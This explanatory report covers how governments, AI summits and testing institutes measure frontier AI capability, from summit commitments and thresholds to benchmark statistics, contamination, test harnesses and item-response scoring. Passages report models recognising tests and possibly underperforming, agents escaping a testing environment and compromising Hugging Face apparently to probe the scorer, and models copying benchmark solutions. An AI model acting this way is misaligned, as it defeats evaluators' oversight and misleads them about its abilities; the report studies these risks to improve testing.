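# How governments and AI summits propose to measure increases in frontier AI capabilities

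## What governments and summits have asked to be measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its release. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers replace these models every few months, and people loosely call each clear step up a new generation. The term has no technical definition, and one company's new generation may be a smaller step than another's minor update. Since 2023 governments have tried to determine how large these steps are. They want to know this partly for its own sake and partly because a law that places duties only on the developers of the most capable models needs a way to identify those models.

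Capability is what a model can do when its users prompt and equip it properly. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A model that can find flaws in banking software has the same capability whoever uses it, but the risk differs a good deal between the bank's own engineers and a criminal gang. The risk also changes if the developer adds safeguards or restricts access.

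Testers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. The score depends on both the model and capability elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget testers use to bring out its best performance. Testers can also compare models with people, ask experts for their judgement, or run trials of uplift, the improvement in people's performance on a task when they have access to a model. A different approach is to measure training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For the largest models, the total exceeds 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros), the figure used in the EU's AI Act.

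A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, at which something has to happen. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability above which a duty, a review or a safeguard applies. Writers use these terms differently. Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold partly by the available mitigations, reserve "red line" for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations, and use "risk threshold" for a threshold defined by the probability and severity of harm. They note that OpenAI writes "risk threshold" where others would write "capability threshold".

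### Level, growth and the crossing of a line

Measuring capabilities involves finding out how capable a model is, how much more capable it is than the last generation, and whether it has crossed a fixed threshold. Officials often write about these three tasks as though they were one.

Suppose testers have 100 software tasks. Last year's model solved 40 and this year's solves 70. The level is now 70, for those tasks and that setup. The growth looks like 30 tasks, but that holds only if both models had the same tools and computing budget. If the testers wrote better supporting software in the meantime, some of the gain came from their work rather than from the model. It also isn't obvious that these 30 tasks are a bigger step than the 15 that next year's model would add by solving 85, since the remaining tasks may be much harder.

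If a regulator sets a threshold at 75, this year's model might score below it now but reach it after another month's work on the prompts. Checking a threshold is easier in one respect, because the test needs to be accurate only around 75 and its scale need not be evenly spaced. A test may therefore work well for one of the three jobs and badly for another.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The request for measurement goes back to the first global AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It describes frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", but does not specify whether "today" means November 2023 or the current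 date. Nearly every general-purpose model that a large developer now releases would qualify under the first reading, while under the second a model drops out of the class as its rivals improve.

The Bletchley Declaration has two short passages on measurement. In one, the signing governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". In the other, they put "appropriate evaluation metrics" on their own agenda, along with tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector. They named no metric or testing body. They expected capabilities to keep increasing and wanted scientific understanding to keep up, but they did not commit in the Declaration to measuring how fast capabilities increase. In a separate statement on safety testing, which the UK government also published, governments recognised that they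 have a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models.

Six months later, ministers meeting in Seoul were more specific. Twenty-seven countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. One capability they described was the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by replicating without permission. They hoped to have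 proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

The Seoul ministers were therefore asking about a threshold, whereas the Bletchley signatories had asked for metrics in general. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "meaningfully" means. Testers need to know who is receiving the help, what that person could have done with a textbook and a search engine, and how large an improvement counts. The Seoul Ministerial Statement doesn't specify any of these, and it contains no numbers. The ministers also listed criteria such as safeguards, deployment context and reach, which concern risk rather than capability, so two testers could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is over the threshold.

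Sixteen companies made a similar promise at the same summit in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the UK government press release, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models and when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep the risk below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies would take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". According to the law firm Freshfields, each company decides for itself what is intolerable. Two companies with equally capable models may therefore make different decisions about whether to continue while both keeping the commitments. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, signed even though its government had not joined the ministers.

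Both promises were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. More organisations had joined the Commitments by 7 February, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that include capability thresholds. Governments seem to have made less progress. In August 2025 Schuett and colleagues, three of whom work at OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy platform, wrote that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

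By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the officials who work on measurement had turned to the more modest problem of how to run a test that other countries would believe. Their plan for the summit, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, was to compare lessons, try their approaches against real-world uses and agree priorities for the next phase, and it did not include a threshold for severe risk.

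### Who does the measuring

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models for the British government. Its American counterpart also began as an AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"; Hindustan Times published the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

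The American centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, who let it test models before release and often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. In May 2026 CAISI, as the centre was then called, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased, and that the agreements also allowed testing in classified environments. Its current tasks, listed on the NIST page headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also compares American systems with those of "adversary" countries. Its 2026 assessments included one of GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu,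 which signed the Seoul Commitments and now trades as Z.ai.

The US centre's position is not secure. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A government can act on unpublished test results, but other governments and courts would have to take them on trust.

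Unlike the two institutes, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under a binding law. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers expert judgements, including for a set of indicators that rate AI capability.

Since November 2024, a network has linked the institutes of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India, the host of the 2026 summit, are not members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. The new name accurately describes the members' work. The British and American institutes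 have also dropped "Safety" from their names.

Early in 2026 the members listed what they agreed on. Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give estimates of uncertainty. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best-case performance or its performance in expected use. This choice matters for thresholds because a measure of typical use could miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would find. According to AISI, the members had not settled how to test whole systems, in which a model works with other software, or whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm.

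Later that year the network finished its first best-practice document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The document advises third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, eliciting capability, and keeping evaluations comparable, both in the settings under which a model produces its answers and in the criteria for scoring them. The French institute added that testers who are short of time and money should first work out what decision the result will inform and what result would change it. All this should make measurements of capability level and growth more trustworthy, but it does not help legislators decide where to set a threshold.

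### What a measure needs before law can rest on it

The best evidence on what experts want from thresholds is a survey by Schuett and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative produced with the Centre for the Governance of AI and OECD.AI. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, they invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 of these 379 people took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any question. A separate public consultation with six open questions drew 45 participants. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative, and acknowledge that they never directly asked survey participants whether thresholds are a good idea.

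The statement about verifiability by outsiders had the highest agreement of all 98, with a mean of 1.56. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored nearly as high, at 1.54. The statement that AI companies alone should set the thresholds had the lowest score, −1.43, although it is close to what the Seoul Commitments provide for.

Enforceability had a mean score of 1.46, although Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents read "enforceable" in two ways, some as a property of the threshold itself and others as a call for legal mechanisms to enforce it. A law needs both a threshold clear enough for an inspector to apply and somebody with the power to demand the measurement. A testing centre that depends on voluntary agreements does not have that power. Respondents cared less about whether a threshold is a number. The statement that it should be one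 scored 0.62, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

Support for a measure that is *available early enough* comes from the consultation, because the survey did not list earliness among its qualities. Nineteen participants saw training compute as having the advantage that it can serve as a proxy for capability before a developer builds or deploys a model. That matters if a developer must secure the model during training, when a test of the finished model would come too late. The surveyed experts were less concerned with measuring this early. They strongly favoured checking models against thresholds before deployment (1.46) but were close to neutral about checking before training (0.46).

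*Hard to game.* Respondents agreed, at 1.20, that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer who wants to avoid a duty can train a model with slightly less compute than the threshold, or make little effort to elicit its abilities. One who wants to look impressive may instead benefit from contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in the training data. This property is in tension with the first, because publishing a test lets outsiders check the result but also lets the tasks leak into the next model's training. As a compromise, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators in the network be as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding sensitive test data.

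*Still meaningful as technology changes.* Benchmarks become saturated when scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models. Compute figures also become outdated as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation. The survey statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" scored 1.47. Schuett and colleagues meant thresholds that officials update often, but the phrase could also mean thresholds that survive technical change untouched. Legislators could write the latter permanently into a statute, whereas thresholds that need updating require someone with the power to revise them. Respondents wanted neither companies nor governments to set thresholds alone, and preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected.

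## Benchmark scores and what a rise in them shows

Developers publish benchmark scores with nearly every model they release, and government institutes run benchmarks of their own. Each score depends on several choices the testers make, and some of these choices can change a score by more than the gap in scores between two generations of models.

### From tasks to a score

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Those in its hardest part, Tier 4, are at research level.

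The testers then write a prompt and decide which tools the model may use. The prompt in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lets the model run Python code for at most 30 seconds at a time and tells it to submit its answer through a separate tool.

Testers next set a budget, either by capping the number of tokens (the words or fragments of words that models read and write) or by choosing a "reasoning effort" setting. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens. More effort generally raises both scores and costs, according to *Best Practice* (2026), the July guidance from NAAIMES, the international network of testing institutes.

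A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Under pass@k scoring, a task counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs but did not solve all the same problems, so its pass@2 was 17%. The single-attempt score is more useful to an accountant who wants one reliable answer, while pass@k is more useful to a security official worried about a hacker who can keep retrying.

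A person or program then has to grade the answers. SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of software tests, one to check that the repair works and another to check that it has broken nothing else. When the answers are prose, a second language model often grades them against a written scheme, and the network advises comparing its grades with human grades on a sample. Graders make mistakes even in mathematics. In January 2026 Epoch found a fault in its grading of one Tier 4 problem and had to credit five model versions with a correct answer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

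### Whether a rise is larger than chance

The score is the share of tasks the model solved. Its standard error is the typical distance between that share and the one the model would get on a very large supply of similar tasks. For a share p of n tasks, the formula is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a careful tester would report 70% ± 9 points. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, gives intervals close to those from this formula. One model's score of 76.5% on 408 chemistry questions has an interval of ±4.2 points, and the same model's 86.4% on 1,273 biology questions has an interval of ±1.8 points.

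Suppose the next model solves 75 of the 100 tasks. Its score has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.3²), about 6.3. The rise of 5 points is only 0.8 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 17. Two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about 43% of the time, so testers cannot distinguish this rise from chance. They would need about 610 tasks for the same two percentages to differ by 1.96 standard errors.

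That calculation treats the two results as separate samples. Both models usually attempt the same tasks, so testers can make the comparison more precise by looking only at the tasks on which the models' results differ. Even then, the 5-point gain isn't statistically significant. In the most favourable case, the new model solves everything the old one did plus five more tasks. By luck alone, all five differences would favour the same model one time in 16, which is more often than the usual standard of one in 20 allows.

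Developers publish differences smaller than this. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports scores of 83.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 84.5% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on MedChemBench, a set of 99 medicinal chemistry problems. The benchmark awards partial credit, so the formula gives only an upper limit of about 5 points for the standard error of the difference. The 1.2-point rise could easily be noise. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 58.2%, is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certainly not noise.

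Running the model several times on each task reduces the effect of randomness on its score, but if the 100 tasks are unrepresentative, the average will still be inaccurate. NIST has tried a family of statistical models on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases these statistical models quantify the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Why ten points can be a smaller gain than eight

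Even when a rise in a benchmark score is clearly real, the same number of points can reflect different gains in capability. A rise from 50% to 60% increases the odds of success, meaning tasks solved for each task failed, from 1 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5. A rise from 90% to 98% increases them from 9 to 49, a factor of about 5.4. A company using the model for routine work would see its failures fall by a fifth after the ten-point rise and by four-fifths after the eight-point rise.

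Item response theory also gives some support for using odds. It is a statistical method that estimates models' ability and tasks' difficulty together, and its simplest form assumes that a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

Odds are not a natural unit of capability, because one more success on a 100-task test can take a model from 98% to 99% and roughly double its odds of success, from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1.

 

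Near the top of a benchmark, a single faulty task can change the odds greatly. Points and odds also both depend on how difficult the tasks are. If a benchmark has 30 tasks that are all slightly too hard for the old model, a small improvement can add 30 points at once.

### Saturation

The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98%.

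The two scores come from different sets of problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI says the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

These corrections can't explain most of the rise. A score of 5% on the original set means two or three problems solved. Even if the best model of July 2025 had also solved all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, it would have scored about a third on the remaining 43, still more than 60 points below GPT-6 Astra.

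A model released after GPT-6 Astra cannot show much improvement on Tier 4, however capable it is. ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, now has the same problem. Ten of the models in ARC Prize's *Results* from June to November 2026 scored 98.5% on it, though their scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 range from 89.2% to 95.8%. ARC-AGI-1 still separates weaker models, such as Reflection's Beam 1.0 at 74.0%, so a regulator could still use it to check a low threshold.

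Part of a benchmark can also saturate before the rest. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in tests of potentially dangerous biology no longer provide information about frontier models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory are the ones relevant to real-world risks. An average over all tasks would make those gains look smaller.

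### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved all the others might score only about 84%.

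The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. Other tests check for work that the description leaves out. In one case, a programmer had fixed three problems together, and the tests check all three fixes although the description covers only one of the problems.

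GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

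This is strong evidence of contamination, but we can't tell from it how many points contamination added. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the six-month rise. But earlier models may have solved some of these tasks in the same way, in which case the tasks contributed less to the rise.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review classed 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken overall.

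If only 70% of the tasks are sound, as estimated, the top-scoring model, at 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete repair passes, and the engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models can also cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Thin tests and copying raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct the 57-point rise.

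The exact share of broken tasks is also uncertain. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher, perhaps partly because it includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

Testers can look for contamination by comparing scores on tasks that a developer has seen with scores on tasks it hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring before the June corrections. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, theScore should have been higher on those problems. Epoch reports that the difference was not statistically significant. An exact test, which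 suits such small groups better than the standard error formula, shows that a gap at least this unlikely would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

### The software around the model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra, both from the same day in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

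| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and almost not at all with the other. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

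Both scores are valid, but for different purposes. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness is meant to show what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Testers need to use the same harness for both generations when they measure growth, and the one that produces the higher score when they check for a dangerous ability. A government that used only the Standard harness would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra by 37 points.

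Scores are easy to misread outside their original context. ARC Prize's table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a difference of about 92 points. If the July score came from the standard software of the time, the like-for-like rise is nearer 55 points.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested. NAAIMES treats this as a threat to external validity, the extent to which test results hold in ordinary use, where such clues are unlikely. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and the network asks evaluators to report this. A model may also recognize a test without writing so, and researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure this. When a test is used to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the most serious possibility is that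 the model performs worse than it would elsewhere, because the tester would then record an unsafe model as safe.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The case shows that testers can't assume a model will work only on the task, though it isn't evidence that the agents hid any ability.

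### What governments have changed

The network's joint exercises deal most directly with differences in test software. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists among its lessons that minor choices, such as the model version or hosting service, may greatly affect results. An exercise in February 2025 covered several languages and cybersecurity. Another, in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The full report on that exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), followed in January. The United States did not take part in the July exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise published by the network.

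Singapore and South Korea have continued with a smaller study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). The two institutes agreed on the main features of the agent software and the grading criteria, then built separate test environments to see whether the findings would differ. Few evaluators check this, because they would have to build everything twice.

In the network's February 2026 consensus, AISI also reported agreement that evaluators should carry out quality checks, such as reading transcripts of the model's work, even when resources are short, and should describe the elicitation behind each result. The network's July guidance recommends that evaluators try out prompts on a handful of tasks, tune them on perhaps 70–80% of the set, and report a score only from the remaining 20–30%, which they haven't looked at. This prevents them from tuning the prompt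 to the tasks used for the reported score.

The split makes the reported score less precise. With 100 tasks, perhaps 25 remain for the reported score, and the standard error of a 70% score rises from 4.6 percentage points to 9.2. The network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more. Its guidance does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of agents, although the network notes that many of the practices apply to agent tests. AISI says that the members will focus particularly on agents in their next round of work.

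A more direct remedy for contamination is to keep the test secret. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The American centre has also worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated the questions, reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them, and Scale withheld the data so that models could not have trained on it. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

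DualChem therefore leaves room for higher scores. With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so two models would need to differ by a little over 5 points before a tester could rule out chance with reasonable confidence. Accuracy on chemistry questions isn't the same as uplift. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use, which reflects their safeguards rather than their capability.

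Secrecy makes faulty tasks harder to find. Most FrontierMath problems were unpublished, and although expert mathematicians had vetted them, Epoch later had to address errors in 42%. Outsiders can't inspect DualChem's questions as engineers inspected SWE-bench Verified, so they depend on Scale and the centre to check them. According to NIST, the centre built a tool to search transcripts of past evaluations for cheating, but a transcript won't necessarily show that a model recognised a test.

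Better testing procedures don't solve saturation. Testers can only replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, whose scores don't continue the old series. Comparing one model's 67% on DualChem with another's 98% on FrontierMath doesn't show which model is more capable, or by how much.

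## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Scores from different tests become comparable once some models have taken both. If models that score 50% on one benchmark usually score 20% on another, the second is harder, and statisticians can estimate by how much. Item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed for exams and psychological tests, makes this estimate for a whole table of results at once. In May 2026 CAISI, the American testing centre, used IRT to conclude that a new Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

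### From a table of results to a scale

CAISI (2026) treats AI models as students and individual tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, all unknown at the start. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and each additional unit of ability multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7.

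Suppose model A solves 80% of the tasks in test 1, and model B solves 50% of test 1 and 20% of test 2, which A never took. Assume all the tasks within a test are equally hard. On test 1, A's odds of solving a task are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1, so A's ability is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. B's odds drop to 1 to 4 on test 2, so test 2 is harder than test 1 by the same amount. A's extra ability offsets the extra difficulty, so its predicted score on test 2 is 50%, the same as B's score on test 1.

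CAISI's fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and no set of abilities and difficulties would reproduce every success and failure in a table that size. Statisticians usually have a computer search for the values that make the full set of observed results most probable. Only the differences between θ and δ matter in the formula, so the statistician also has to choose the scale's zero point.

CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and, within each domain, to each benchmark. If every task counted equally instead, a benchmark with 500 tasks would affect the score far more than one with 30. No statistical test can show whether CAISI's weights are right. They make abstract puzzles count as much as software engineering, and a government worried mainly about cyberattacks might prefer other weights.

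The method works even when some results are missing. Technical problems left CAISI without a result for GPT-5.4 mini on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but it could still give the model a combined score. It also ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, and estimated the rest from the fit. The formula σ(θ − δ) gives the model's chance of success on each challenge it did not attempt, and averaging over all the challenges gives an estimated score of 32%.

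School surveys leave such gaps on purpose. In the international reading survey PIRLS, each pupil answers only part of the test. According to PIRLS's *Scaling Achievement Data*, the survey uses IRT with multiple imputation, which fills in each pupil's result several times with different plausible values. The spread among those values shows how uncertain the filled-in results are. CAISI published a single figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score. When CAISI reprinted that figure in July, it was the only score in the table without a margin of error.

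### What 261 points mean

CAISI scales its ability scores so that a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. Elo ratings in chess use the same convention, and CAISI labels its scores "Elo" after them.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% (imputed) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
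| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 261 points above Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The corresponding ratio of odds is

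10^(261/400) ≈ 4.5

If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 4.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 would solve it about 82% of the time (4.5/5.5). The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the two models is 261 ± 39 points, and the ratio of their odds is between 3.6 and 5.6. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, an odds ratio of about 14.

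These ratios apply to a single task, and scores on whole benchmarks usually differ by less than the ratios imply. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, Opus 4.6 scored 46%. Odds 4.5 times as high would put GPT-5.5 at 79%, but it scored 71%. One likely reason is that both models solve the easiest challenges and neither solves the hardest, so only those in between contribute to the gap.

### How a score becomes "eight months behind"

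To convert a gap in points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and finds when American models reached the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country. The horizontal distance between the lines is the typical lag, which CAISI again put at roughly eight months.

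The statistical error in this figure is small, about two weeks either way. If we give GPT-5 the same score as DeepSeek V4 Pro, 800, American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. The margin of error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is ±28 points, which is about half a month's gain at that rate.

The pace is less steady. On the same assumption, the first 199 of those points took six months, up to the release of Opus 4.6, and the other 261 took two and a half months. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and CAISI's line uses more models. But if the frontier speeds up, the same gap in points converts to fewer months, even though the trailing model is no better. A developer that trails by eight months may also need more or less time than that to close the gap, because the leaders will have moved by then and it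 may be progressing at a different speed.

### Why DeepSeek's own tests gave two months

DeepSeek's technical report used different benchmarks. CAISI says that on those, the model appeared about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond. The dispute is therefore mostly about which benchmarks to include.

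If the IRT model were exactly right, the choice of tests wouldn't matter much. This property is called invariance, and the statistical software company Stata defines it in its glossary to mean that ability estimates should be the same whichever items they are based on. Two sets of tests that give two months and eight months don't satisfy it. Either the tests measure different abilities, or something other than ability, such as contamination, raised the scores on one set.

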